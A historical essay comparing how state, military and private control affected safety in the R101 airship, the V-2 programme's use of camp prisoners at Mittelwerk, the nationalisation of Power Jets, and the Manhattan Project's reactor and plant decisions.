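Thomson was probably less reckless than this makes him look. He had accepted two long delays, he refused requests for joyrides in 1930, and he said that he relied on his officials' technical judgement. But his officials knew what he wanted. Davison lists Colmore's poor judgement about what to report to the ministry among the causes of the disaster. If Thomson never heard that the cover had no margin of safety, he may have been sincere when he promised that safety came first.

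The best-known account of the two ships is by the novelist Nevil Shute, who had been R100's chief calculator under his real name, N. S. Norway. His autobiography, *Slide Rule* (1954), treated them as a contest between private and state enterprise, which private enterprise won. Men from the R101 side objected strongly. Thomas Cave-Browne-Cave, who had been in charge of its engines, called the account unreliable. Sir Alfred Pugsley corrected the story that Cardington had wasted £40,000 on a hull section that it then scrapped. The section was built for testing, which was a sensible precaution. Shute had a rival's grievances, but his critics were also defending their own work and their dead friends. His central complaint about the ministry does not rest on his account alone, because Moore-Brabazon reached much the same view from the evidence.

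Shute's account cannot establish that R100 was safe. It flew to Montreal and back in the summer of 1930, but its cover leaked so badly that the gasbags could get soaked. In 1927 its designer, Barnes Wallis, found faulty material in the frame and sent Burney recommendations for better inspection. Two months later he complained that Burney had not discussed them with him. Shute himself wrote in 1933 that neither airship had been ready for a long flight, and that R100's crew "got away with it".

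R100 therefore gives only weak evidence that a private builder was safer. The stronger evidence comes from inside the R101 programme, where competent people noticed most of the dangers but could not stop the flight. After the ministry's R101 crashed, the Prime Minister, Ramsay MacDonald, told MPs that the whole policy needed review, according to Hansard's *Statement by the Prime Minister*. Because of the crash, the government gave up airships in 1931 and scrapped R100, and Burney's company lost its ship and its business.

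### From rocket amateurs to Mittelwerk

German rocketry began with volunteers. The Society for Space Travel, founded in 1927, was a club of engineers, students and enthusiasts. In 1930 some of its members started testing small liquid-fuelled rockets at a disused ammunition site in Berlin. They had little money and took considerable risks, mostly with their own lives. Max Valier, one of the society's founders, died in May 1930 when an engine he was testing exploded.

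The Army was interested in rockets as long-range weapons. A demonstration by the Berlin group in 1932 failed, but later that year the Army hired one of its members, the 20-year-old Wernher von Braun, to do secret research at its Kummersdorf range. The Army and the new Nazi government then suppressed private rocketry. By 1934 the Berlin site had closed, and officials had restricted publications about rockets. The suppression removed the Army's competitors, and with them the people outside the Army who understood the work well enough to criticise it.

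The first deaths under the Army resembled Valier's. In 1934 Kurt Wahmke, a physicist at Kummersdorf, chose to run a very dangerous experiment, testing hydrogen peroxide premixed with alcohol as a fuel. He was standing next to it when it exploded, killing him and two assistants.

In 1937 the German Army moved its rocket work to a large new centre at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, with von Braun as technical director. The rocket that became the V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, and Hitler approved it for production. Building thousands of V-2s required far more workers than the research had.

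In an interview published by the National WWII Museum, a historian explains that the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, became important to the programme only because of the decision to use camp prisoners. *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*, an enthusiast's history, dates that decision to 4 August 1943, when Peenemünde reportedly settled on 10 to 15 prisoners for every German worker. Two weeks later British bombers attacked Peenemünde, and Hitler ordered V-2 production underground, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020). If the 4 August date is right, the raid explains the move into tunnels but not the use of prisoners. Some prisoners were already at Peenemünde and at another planned V-2 factory.

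The new site was a network of tunnels near Nordhausen in central Germany. The first 107 prisoners arrived from the Buchenwald camp on 28 August 1943. In September the Armaments Ministry under Albert Speer set up a state-owned company, Mittelwerk, to assemble the rockets. The SS ran the prisoners' camp, called Dora, and the SS head of construction, Hans Kammler, became the dominant figure at the site.

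The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* reports that during the first winter Kammler gave little priority to building huts above ground because that would have taken labour from the tunnels. Thousands of prisoners therefore slept underground next to the blasting. They worked 12-hour days in dust and fumes, with little water and with oil drums for toilets. Some did not see daylight for months. Registered deaths rose from five in September to 669 in January. The SS also sent away three transports of a thousand dying prisoners each, which brought the effective toll to nearly 6,000 by the beginning of April 1944.

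Deaths at Dora fell sharply that spring, after the remaining prisoners moved into huts and assembly of the rockets began. Better housing would therefore probably have saved many lives in the winter. Kammler and Speer had a working factory by late December, and by their standards the system had succeeded.

Later improvements in conditions also served production. Mittelwerk supplied shoes and small rewards to get better work from the prisoners. In June 1944 it had to forbid its German employees from beating prisoners or stabbing them with sharp instruments. Meanwhile the SS moved exhausted prisoners to harsher work or to other camps, where they were more likely to die. Conditions worsened again in 1945 as trains brought prisoners from Auschwitz and other camps in the east. More than 8,000 people died when the SS evacuated the area in April. The museum puts the death toll for the whole camp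 system at over 20,000.

The company assembled roughly 6,000 V-2s, so this comes to more than three deaths per rocket. But that figure is misleading, because most prisoners in the system were digging tunnels and building sites for other projects, including aircraft and fuel production. The deaths of the first winter are much more directly connected to the V-2, because those prisoners were converting the tunnels into its factory.

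Sources differ on how completely the SS controlled the programme by the end. Friedrich Fromm, the general above the Army's rocket staff, lost his position after the attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Von Braun, the V-2, and Slave Labor* (2020) concludes that the SS then had total control of production, and that Walter Dornberger, the Army officer in charge of development, reported to the head of the SS, Heinrich Himmler. But the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that Mittelwerk never formally left Speer's ministry. The Army, the ministry and the SS all wanted the rockets, and none had any reason to defend the prisoners against the others.

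Prisoners who objected risked death. The SS hanged men for sabotage, often on little evidence, and in March 1944 it locked up two senior prisoners who had refused to carry out an execution. German engineers had more freedom to object, though it is hard to know how much. The Gestapo arrested von Braun the same month, apparently over indiscreet remarks about the war rather than any protest about prisoners.

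In Air & Space Magazine's *How Much Did Wernher von Braun Know, and When Did He Know It?*, biographer Michael Neufeld rejects the defence that von Braun was trapped, because von Braun was comfortable with the regime until the last year or two of the war. In *Engineering Consent*, a study of Peenemünde's staff, Petersen attributes their conduct partly to fear, alongside ambition and military pressure. Both accounts fit the timing, since by the time an engineer had seen the tunnels and come to dislike what he saw, he had spent years in a secret military organisation where refusing was dangerous.

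State ownership alone does not explain Mittelwerk. German companies also used camp prisoners, and the instrument maker Askania had some working in the same tunnels. A private rocket firm in Nazi Germany might well have done what Mittelwerk did. But the Army could obtain thousands of prisoners through the SS, which a club of amateurs could not have done.

The people who had started the work benefited from the collapse. American forces took many of the engineers to the United States, and the University of Alabama in Huntsville notes that no engineer was a defendant in the 1947 trial over the camp. Mittelwerk's general director was tried and acquitted. Arthur Rudolph, its production manager, later helped build the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. He gave up his US citizenship in 1984 after a Justice Department investigation.

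### Power Jets and its nationalisation

Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930. In January 1936 he and two former officers founded Power Jets with the help of an investment bank but no official backing. They spent about £2,000 on the first engine that year and ran it in April 1937. Money was so short that they often built the next version from parts of the last.

The early tests were dangerous for anyone nearby, though as at Kummersdorf, the people who accepted the risk were mostly the ones exposed to it. On some of the first runs, leaked fuel made the engine race out of control, and people ran for cover. By 1941 the company was working for the government. That year, its engineers injected liquid ammonia into an engine to increase its thrust. The engine sped up so much that the needles went off their dials, and the engineers used water instead in later trials.

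The Air Ministry began to support the work after the first engine ran, and Power Jets soon depended on state contracts. The government could therefore decide who would build Power Jets' engines long before it owned the company. It gave production to the car maker Rover in 1940. When that arrangement went badly, the government had Rolls-Royce take over the project around the end of 1942, with Whittle's team as advisers. Rolls-Royce then developed the engines for the Meteor, the first British jet fighter to enter service.

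In March 1944 Whittle reluctantly agreed to let Sir Stafford Cripps's ministry nationalise Power Jets for £135,000. The ministry had forced the sale of Short Brothers the year before, and Power Jets had hardly any choice either, because the state was its only important customer and could have stopped its contracts.

The government then merged Power Jets with its own turbine researchers to form the National Gas Turbine Establishment. Established engine makers did not want a state competitor, and the new body had to do mostly research rather than design engines for production. Whittle resigned in early 1946 because he disagreed with this policy, and many of his senior engineers also left. The last remains of the company disappeared in 1948.

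No one can show that nationalising Power Jets affected safety, because there are no comparable records of test accidents from before and after the purchase. There is also no earlier service record to compare, since the RAF's first jet fighter, the Meteor, did not reach a squadron until July 1944, four months after the purchase. Rolls-Royce made the Meteor's engines, so the change of owner at Power Jets probably made little difference to the safety of Meteor pilots. The government cancelled a supersonic aircraft, the Miles M.52, in February 1946, and an official later cited the danger to pilots. But money was also short, and the government could have cancelled its own contract for the aircraft without owning Power Jets.

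The clearest loss was the organisation itself, because the team that had built the first engines broke up within about two years of the purchase. This could have mattered for safety if nobody else had understood jet engines, but Rolls-Royce had worked closely with Whittle's team for years.

### Why the three outcomes differed

The extent of state ownership does not explain the differences, since the government owned both R101 and, eventually, Power Jets, and only R101 led to a disaster. Sharing the danger makes the people in charge careful about the risks they recognise, but does little about those they have persuaded themselves to ignore. Thomson, Colmore and Richmond all died aboard R101, which they presumably believed would reach India.

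The position of the people who could see the danger matters more. McWade could refuse his approval in writing, but the ministry that employed him could overrule him. A prisoner at Dora could not safely complain, and the Army had already closed down the independent rocket groups. Several organisations kept developing jet engines throughout the war, and Power Jets, Rolls-Royce and the government's own researchers could all recognise a bad design. That may have prevented accidents, although no surviving comparison can prove it.

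Deadlines made the lack of a veto more dangerous. R101 had to leave in time for Thomson's plans, and Mittelwerk had to produce rockets before the huts were ready. British jet engines were also urgent wartime work, but when production at Rover went badly, the government could move it to Rolls-Royce. It had no other airship it was willing to send to India, because R100's engines ran on petrol, the wrong fuel for the tropics.

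Mittelwerk differs from the other two cases because Kammler was willing to let prisoners die to finish the tunnels sooner. He already knew the death rate, so a better inspector could not have solved the problem by reporting it to him. The Air Ministry, by contrast, wanted its passengers to arrive alive, and an independent veto would have helped it protect them.

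## American uranium research passes from universities to the Army, 1939–1943

American uranium research passed from universities to the Army in stages. It began in university laboratories in 1939, and the Army took over the research contracts in May 1943. In between, successive committees made the decisions, and some of the scientists who had started the work lost their place in it while civilians were still in charge.

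At first, the government paid for very little of the research. Gosling reports that private foundations funded most of it in 1939 and 1940. In March 1939, George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy and arranged for the physicist Enrico Fermi to meet its representatives. The representatives expressed interest and asked the physicists to keep them informed.

### The physicists' own censorship

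Some physicists were already trying to limit what Germany could learn from their work. In the spring of 1939, a small group of émigrés centred on Leo Szilard, a Hungarian at Columbia, asked colleagues to stop publishing on fission. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, apparently because an American journal had printed a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined. Publication continued for about another year. A voluntary ban of this kind needs almost everyone to take part, because a German reader could learn as much from one French paper as from several American ones.

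In April 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed that the National Research Council set up a committee to control what American scientific journals published. Editors with doubts about a uranium paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other five members of his panel and then told the editor whether to print it. The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest, and its members included Edwin Fred, who later led the National Academy of Sciences' study of biological warfare.

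No law required anyone to cooperate. Smyth, a physicist who sat on later uranium committees, calls the arrangement very successful. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes the censorship a little more cautiously, as "fairly complete" more than a year after the first attempt. It is hard to know how long voluntary censorship would have lasted, because war work soon absorbed most physicists and editors had few papers left to send for review.

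The halt in publication was a safety decision meant to make a German bomb less likely. It did not address laboratory accidents. Authors gave up credit for their discoveries, at least until after the war. But the people who censored the papers understood them, and physicists could still discuss the work among themselves. The Army later restricted those discussions too.

### From the Briggs committee to General Groves

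In October 1939 President Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, after Szilard and others had persuaded Albert Einstein to write to him. Lyman Briggs, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee, and the other members were an Army officer and a Navy officer. They could recommend spending, but the universities still decided how to do the research. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000 for Columbia.

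In June 1940 Roosevelt moved uranium research further from the armed services by putting the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, Bush gained control of the money and dropped the two officers. But he deferred to the Army and Navy on membership and excluded the foreign-born scientists who had provided most of the first committee's expertise. Five of the six members of Breit's censorship panel sat on the new committee. The sixth, the Hungarian Eugene Wigner, did not, though Breit still consulted him privately. Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy, had no seat either, partly because of the new emphasis on security.

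In June 1941 Bush became director of the OSRD, reporting directly to the President. The NDRC, now under the chemist James Conant, could only advise him. In October Roosevelt told Bush to speed up the uranium work but not to go beyond research and development, according to the Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab*. Roosevelt also limited discussion of general policy to six people: himself, Vice-President Wallace, Secretary of War Stimson, the Army's chief of staff, Bush and Conant. None was a nuclear physicist, so the laboratories had lost their say over the purpose of the work before the United States entered the war.

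That December Bush took uranium research out of the NDRC altogether and put three physical scientists in charge of it: Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey. A separate board of engineers planned the plants. The uranium advisory committee, by then called the S-1 Section, learned of this at a meeting. Smyth, a member, writes in his chapter on the reorganisation that nobody had formally consulted the committee, though most members strongly favoured the change.

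Bush proposed giving the project to the Army. He told the policy group in December 1941 that the Army should take over when full-scale construction began, and he repeated the proposal to the President on 9 March 1942 in a letter reprinted as *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942). Roosevelt replied two days later, in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (Roosevelt, 1942), that he had no objection if Bush was certain that the War Department had provided for "absolute secrecy". He set no condition about accidents or health, and Bush had not suggested one. Equally little was said about safety when President Wilson transferred gas research in 1918.

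The Army took over mainly because the job was so large. In December 1941 Bush expected research and pilot plants to cost $4 million to $5 million. By May 1942 Conant estimated that taking all five promising methods to the production stage would cost $500 million. He and Bush also feared that Germany might be ahead. The work would need large amounts of scarce material, so someone had to secure priority for it over other war projects. The Army's Corps of Engineers, unlike the universities, was used to building on this scale.

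Some of the work had already moved from universities to companies. The contracts attached to Bush's letter total about $2.6 million, of which companies held about $1.5 million. One company was to supply 30 tons of uranium metal for $400,000, more than any university was receiving under a single contract.

In June 1942 Roosevelt approved dividing the work between the OSRD and the Army. The OSRD kept university research and the studies for pilot plants. The Army took over process development, engineering design, procurement and the choice of sites, so it would now decide how far a dangerous plant should be from a town. The engineers' planning board soon had nothing to do. Bush also replaced the S-1 Section with a six-member executive committee, which included Compton, Lawrence and Urey, and made some of the other scientists consultants. The committee voted on recommendations and Bush usually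 followed them, but only he could commit the OSRD's money.

The Army formally established the Manhattan District on 13 August, under Colonel James Marshall. At this stage the scientists complained that the Army was too cautious. The Department of Energy's *Groves and the MED* describes how Marshall postponed buying a site in Tennessee pending further study, while the scientists pressed him to buy it at once. The two sides had no agreed way to settle such disputes.

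On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge. He had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to acquire the Tennessee site and obtained a higher priority for materials. Marshall stayed as district engineer but now reported to Groves. Groves believed the war left no time for the usual progress from laboratory research to development, even if this meant giving up some scientific caution.

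Bush tried to keep a place for scientists through the Military Policy Committee, which Stimson's policy group created on 23 September. Bush was chairman, with Conant as his alternate, and the other members were a general and an admiral. Groves sat with them and carried out their policies. The committee planned materials, research, production, strategy and tactics. Smyth's list of its duties doesn't include health or accidents, though the committee could presumably have discussed them.

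Bush's plan worked for Bush and Conant more than for the scientists in the laboratories. As late as June 1943, *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (Roosevelt, 1943) described the work as under Groves's immediate supervision and the general direction of Bush's committee, but Compton, Lawrence and Urey had no seats on that committee. They could speak to Groves directly or advise through the S-1 Executive Committee, whose recommendations were usually followed but had never been binding.

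On 1 May 1943 the Army took over the OSRD's research and development contracts, which Smyth treats as the beginning of complete Army control. In July General Groves formally appointed Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman as his scientific advisers. The S-1 Executive Committee met once more after the transfer, in September.

### Objections at Chicago and Du Pont's terms

Much of the resistance came from the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, which Compton had set up at the University of Chicago in January 1942 to develop reactors and plutonium chemistry. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves described an early visit there. The physicists were considering five ways to cool a production reactor, and the cooling system is central to a reactor's safety. Groves wanted the choice narrowed so that engineering could begin, and by the end of the morning he had got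 them to agree on two. Helium was the favourite, though the project later returned to water.

Groves also claimed to have found a tenfold arithmetical error on the physicists' blackboard while they were calculating how much material a bomb would need. They corrected it and told him that the result was still accurate only to a factor of ten. This is Groves's own story, and he enjoyed telling it, but it illustrates how an outsider can help people who know much more physics.

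Szilard resented the new arrangements most openly. According to Groves, he wanted a committee of scientists to replace Bush and Conant. Groves thought Szilard expected to dominate it, but Groves was a rival guessing at his motives. The proposal would have given the people who best understood the work more power over it, but they would also have been judging their own plans.

There was wider opposition to industrial control. In June 1942, before Groves arrived, Compton told his staff that he wanted an industrial company to take over production. Groves's memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025), calls the response a "near rebellion". In October, several scientists told Groves that they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves if he gave them 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. He thought this absurd,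 and pointed out that construction later required 45,000 workers. He was comparing construction workers with design staff, but he was surely right that the scientists had underestimated the job. The scientists still knew far more than any company about how a chain reaction might go wrong.

Herbert Anderson, a physicist who worked with Fermi, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Meet DuPont* that some academics also distrusted big companies because they thought the companies were only out for profit.

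Groves also insisted on compartmentalisation. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, traces the project's extreme secrecy to later readings of Roosevelt's two-word condition. At Los Alamos, the new weapons laboratory in New Mexico, most scientists wanted to exchange information freely, and in June 1943 its director, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote a compromise policy. At Chicago, Szilard also objected to compartmentalisation. But civilians had also seen secrecy as a way to control scientists. In February 1942 Bush overrode the Navy's refusal to clear Compton, who had signed some political petitions. Bush argued that it could be safer to bring doubtful scientists into the project, where the government could watch them. He thought the government might eventually have to do this with almost every physicist who knew the subject.

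Groves chose Du Pont, a chemical company with long experience making explosives, to design, build and run the plutonium plants. Its executives hesitated. They sent engineers to Chicago for a week and concluded that regular production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. Groves admits that a runaway reactor might have spread radioactive material over a wide area. When the board met, the company's president, Walter Carpenter, warned the directors that the hazards could nearly destroy Du Pont. Papers explaining the project lay face down in front of them, and Carpenter said that anyone could read them before voting. No director did, and the board approved the contract.

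Groves issued Du Pont a letter of intent on 1 December 1942. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* sets out the terms that followed. Du Pont would recover its costs and receive a fee of one dollar. The government would own any patents and cover any losses or liabilities, and the company would leave the atomic weapons business after the war. Critics had called Du Pont a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and it did not want to be accused of profiteering again. It later returned 33 cents of the fee because the war had ended before the contract did. In 1946 it gave up its plant at Hanford, in Washington State, although the government had asked it to stay.

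The indemnity mattered most for safety. In a passage excerpted as Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves explains that ordinary insurance was impossible because insurers would have needed to know the secret, and even then they could not have estimated the likelihood or size of a disaster. He also had in mind the workers who had painted watch dials with radium and become ill years later. So the government accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards, and Roosevelt initialled a letter approving this. The University of Chicago also received an indemnity, according to a Department of Energy memo (1985).

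An insurer often inspects a plant and can refuse to cover it, so secrecy had removed a possible outside check on safety. The indemnity also gave Du Pont less financial reason to be careful, though its reactor design at Hanford would still be cautious. Du Pont had insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, which Compton and Groves both welcomed, and the Met Lab now supplied the company with the science.

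### The reactor under the stands

Compton made the last large safety decision inside the university when he chose where to build the first reactor. According to Gosling, the S-1 Executive Committee, which included Compton, had agreed that a forest site at Argonne would be safer than a populous area. Argonne was about 25 miles south-west of Chicago. But construction workers there went on strike, and by late October the buildings clearly would not be ready until the end of the year. Fermi suggested using a squash court beneath the stands of Stagg Field, a disused football stadium on campus.

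Compton told him to go ahead without telling the university's president, Robert Hutchins. UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* quotes Compton's explanation. He knew the rules required him to ask, but thought that Hutchins, a lawyer by training, "was in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". Compton expected Hutchins to refuse for the university's sake and believed that refusing would be wrong, so he took the responsibility himself.

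Compton had a good technical case. Fermi's group had built dozens of smaller piles and used their measurements to predict how a larger one would behave. Cadmium rods absorbed neutrons and suppressed the reaction until someone withdrew them. The crews took measurements as they added layers of graphite and uranium. Smyth notes in his appendix on the experiment that these measurements showed the pile had reached critical size before the planned sphere was complete, so the crews did not need to finish it.

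Fermi also expected the reaction to grow slowly. Nearly all the neutrons from fission emerge immediately, but slightly less than one in a hundred emerge later, often after several seconds. In a pile only just past criticality, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons. Fermi calculated that the power would take some minutes to double, which would give the operators plenty of time to push a rod back in, and Compton checked the figures. If they had gone much further past criticality, the immediate neutrons alone could have sustained the growth, and the power might have risen too fast for anyone to react.

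The experimenters took further precautions on 2 December. A physicist stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod, and three men waited above the pile to pour a cadmium solution over it if needed. That afternoon George Weil withdrew the last control rod in stages, and the pile sustained a chain reaction. More than 40 people watched, but residents of the surrounding neighbourhood did not know about the experiment.

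The government had a chance to stop the experiment, but Groves, an Army officer with the power to object, allowed it to proceed in a city. Gosling writes that Compton had told neither the S-1 Executive Committee nor Groves about the new site. When the committee found out in November, Groves and a group of scientists that included Lawrence and Oppenheimer spent several days reviewing the plan and concluded that it posed little danger. In Isegoria's *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the* (2025), another excerpt from his memoir, Groves instead says that he discussed the suggestion with Compton and had "serious misgivings", but did not interfere. The two accounts could both be true if this conversation took place after the committee found out.

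Academic control therefore did not guarantee caution. Compton was a civilian academic and Nobel laureate who understood the danger, but he put the schedule ahead of the safer site and kept the decision from Hutchins, the one person at the university who could have refused it. R101's inspector could at least put his objection in writing before his superiors overruled him, whereas Hutchins never had the chance to object. The university's leaders probably would not have resisted anyway, since one of its vice-presidents reportedly told Compton that victory mattered much more than the university's survival.

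The pressure of war explains much of this, and Compton might have waited for Argonne in peacetime. A single successful test is weak evidence that the risk was small, so the safe result doesn't settle whether he was right. The quality of the calculations and safeguards, which other physicists reviewed, is better evidence in his favour.

The hurry may not have been necessary. The crews built the pile in 16 days, so if they had been able to start at Argonne on 1 January, they might have finished about six and a half weeks later than they did at Stagg Field. Getting the result sooner reassured the project's leaders and gave Du Pont's engineers something to work from. But Groves had already committed to building the plutonium plants when he issued the company's letter of intent the day before the test. In 1943 the Met Lab took the pile apart and rebuilt it at Argonne.

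## Reactor and plant safety at Hanford and Oak Ridge, 1942–1949

By the end of 1942 General Groves had a company to build the plutonium plants but no site for them. Bill Wilcox, an Oak Ridge historian, told Voices of the Manhattan Project that when the Army began looking for its Tennessee site, the planners already meant to pursue both plutonium and uranium-235 but did not know how large the reactors would be. Groves later decided that Tennessee was the wrong place for the full-size reactors.

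### Putting distance around the reactors

Groves explained in his memoir that a reactor at the Tennessee site might run out of control and throw radioactive material into the air while the wind was blowing towards Knoxville, about 20 miles away. The same accident could have disabled the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

Groves consulted Chicago scientists and Du Pont engineers, then set the requirements for a new site. No town of a thousand people could lie within 20 miles of a reactor, or of the plants that would separate plutonium from used fuel. Main roads and railways had to be ten miles away, and laboratories eight. The workers' village had to be at least ten miles upwind, so that the prevailing wind would carry a leak away from it. The plants also needed 25,000 gallons of water a minute and a great deal of electricity.

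Two Du Pont engineers and an Army officer spent Christmas week inspecting sites in the West. By 2 January 1943 the engineers had recommended Hanford, a dry, thinly populated stretch of the Columbia River in Washington State. The Army eventually acquired an area there half the size of Rhode Island. According to Gosling, the three wartime reactors stood about six miles apart along the river, and the separation plants were nearly ten miles to the south. An accident at one reactor was therefore less likely to stop work at the others.

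The Army chose empty land both for safety and to hide the project. It did not tell the state government or the local people what it wanted the land for. The siting rules greatly reduced the number of people an accident could harm, but those who still lived downwind could not object or prepare. During the war, Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation. ACHRE, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments that President Clinton set up in 1994, reports that Groves refused because it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project".

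Du Pont was stricter than Arthur Compton, the head of the Met Lab, about how far reactors should be from people. The company had agreed to build a smaller pilot reactor to supply plutonium for experiments, and Compton wanted it at Argonne. John Wheeler, a physicist whom Chicago had assigned to work with Du Pont, estimated that an accident that vaporised the fuel would deposit lethal radiation up to five miles away. Crawford Greenewalt, who managed the technical work for Du Pont, found that 8,750 people lived within that distance of Argonne.

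Greenewalt and his colleague Roger Williams judged the risk at Argonne too great, and Williams moved the reactor to Oak Ridge. The move left nine months instead of eleven to run the pilot separation plant before the first full-size one opened. Compton, who had just tested the first reactor inside the city, had called Argonne safe and took the decision badly.

Du Pont would build the pilot reactor but not run it. Greenewalt wrote that if Chicago took responsibility while Du Pont's staff trained there, "we get what we want and duck liability". So the company still worried about liability, even though the government had promised to cover its losses.

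Chicago's staff started the pilot reactor a little less carefully than their directors wanted. *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor* (Snell and Weinberg, 1964) describes a night crew loading uranium in November 1943, under strict instructions not to reach criticality before the directors came to work in the morning. But the reactor needed less fuel than the staff had calculated, and at four in the morning a physicist knocked on the directors' doors to tell them that it was about to run or already running.

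### Du Pont's spare channels and the xenon shutdown

Each Hanford reactor was a block of graphite about 35 feet high, with 2,004 tubes running from front to back. Operators pushed uranium slugs sealed in aluminium cans into the tubes, and river water flowed around the slugs to carry off the heat. The design power was 250 megawatts. The experimental pile under the football stands had needed no cooling system.

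Du Pont's engineers provided backups in case individual systems failed. Nine horizontal rods controlled the reaction, and 29 vertical safety rods could drop into the block from above. If rods jammed, operators could use a boron solution as a last resort to absorb neutrons. Steam-driven pumps backed up the electric cooling-water pumps, and elevated tanks could supply water by gravity if both sets failed. The control room had a gauge for each tube, so operators could find a fault in one tube among two thousand.

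Early in 1943 Greenewalt also asked what would happen if a reactor "blew up" during an inversion, when a layer of warm air traps cooler air near the ground. The first calculations suggested that radioactive gas could endanger the nearby town of Pasco, so he asked for more weather data before deciding exactly where to put the reactors. For ordinary operation, he had basins built to hold the used cooling water while some of its radioactivity decayed. The Nuclear Museum's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017) notes that the water then went back into the river, which still received large amounts of radioactive material.

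The Chicago physicists thought Du Pont was wasting time. Eugene Wigner, whose group had produced the basic water-cooled design, estimated that the company had lost four months. He and Enrico Fermi also thought its engineers were too strict about precise measurements in the shielding. Groves had his adviser Richard Tolman look into this. Tolman found that Du Pont had already relaxed its standards at several points to save time, and advised it to look for more places to do so.

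Du Pont and the physicists also disagreed about the number of tubes. Greenewalt insisted on several hundred more than the physicists' calculations required. Du Pont's engineers knew less nuclear physics, but they had more experience with factories that did not work as designed. Each extra tube required additional precise drilling through graphite and, if it was to be used, additional plumbing. The physicists trusted their calculations and feared that Germany might be ahead, so they saw the spare tubes as an expensive delay.

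The first reactor, known as B, started up on 26 September 1944 with Fermi present. The operators raised its power to 9 megawatts, but the reaction then weakened and eventually stopped.

The staff considered six explanations, including leaking water, leaking gas and boron solution escaping from the safety system. They eliminated these one by one, and on 28 September the reactor failed again in the same way. On 30 September an Army captain who kept a daily record at Hanford wrote that the reactor might be producing something that poisoned it. By 3 October the staff had identified the poison as xenon-135, and Walter Zinn confirmed the effect that day in an experimental reactor at Argonne.

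When uranium splits, some of the fragments decay into xenon-135 over several hours. This gas strongly absorbs neutrons, so as it accumulates, fewer neutrons are left to split uranium, and the chain reaction dies out. Then no new fragments form, and the xenon already present decays with a half-life of about nine hours. The reactor can soon start again, but xenon then builds up and shuts it down again.

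More uranium supplies more neutrons, so the operators could overcome the poison by putting fuel in the spare tubes. They loaded more of these tubes in stages and reached 124 megawatts at the end of November. Workers spent December fitting water connections to about 400 tubes that lacked them. On 4 February 1945, with 2,002 tubes loaded, the reactor reached its full 250 megawatts. Without the extra tubes, Du Pont would have had to rebuild the reactor or run it at much lower power, and the plutonium bomb might not have been ready that summer.

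The shutdown threatened production rather than lives, since a reactor that stops by itself is unlikely to run away. It is still good evidence for the value of a safety margin, because the spare tubes solved a problem nobody knew about when Greenewalt ordered them. Groves asked angrily why the earlier reactors had not revealed the problem, and Compton explained that temperature changes had masked it in the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge.

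The operators learned quickly from the first reactor, B. It had 70 emergency shutdowns in its first four months, compared with 21 at the second reactor, D, and eight at the third, F. A later shutdown, in March 1945, occurred when a balloon carrying a Japanese incendiary bomb hit a power line and cut the electricity for two minutes. The backup water supply was meant to keep a stopped reactor cool during such a power failure.

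The Army and Du Pont contributed to safety in different ways. Groves approved the large distances, but he also imposed the deadline and the secrecy, and he forbade the evacuation drill. Du Pont insisted on most of the margins inside the reactor, and Groves deserves some credit for letting it do so even when famous physicists complained. In August 1943 he also had a committee hear Wigner's grievances and the case Wigner's group made for a second type of reactor as insurance, but he approved only a small experimental version.

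Ordinary workplace accidents were relatively rare for such a large project. The Nuclear Museum reports 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries across the Manhattan Project between January 1943 and June 1945, a rate about 62 per cent below that of private industry. The comparison is reassuring about falls, burns and machinery, but it is of little use for judging harm from radiation, which may cause cancer decades later.

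### Secrecy and the stored uranium at Oak Ridge

Companies enriched uranium at Oak Ridge under Army contracts. Most of the staff were preparing to handle and store enriched uranium without knowing how much of it they could safely put together. Scientists at Los Alamos understood how the material behaved, but the Army's rule of compartmentalisation separated them from the Oak Ridge staff. Senior people at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium, but many others had no idea what they were making.

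In *Los Alamos From Below*, a lecture given decades later, Richard Feynman recalled how Los Alamos learned of the danger at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring the enrichment of its uranium, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to help. The Army objected at first because it wanted to keep the knowledge at Los Alamos. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling containers of uranium solution around and asked whether they would handle the enriched material the same way, and they said they saw no reason not to.

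The Army had told the officers in charge roughly how much uranium a bomb would need, and they had concluded that the plant would never have enough in one place to be dangerous. The Army had not explained the physics they needed to apply that figure to a factory, so they did not know that an accidental chain reaction could start under quite different conditions.

Oppenheimer asked Segrè to inspect the whole plant, while two groups at the laboratory calculated safe limits. Feynman, who was still in his twenties, then went to explain the results. In a passage reprinted in Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, he says the situation was even worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large group of boxes in one room but missed another group on the other side of the same wall.

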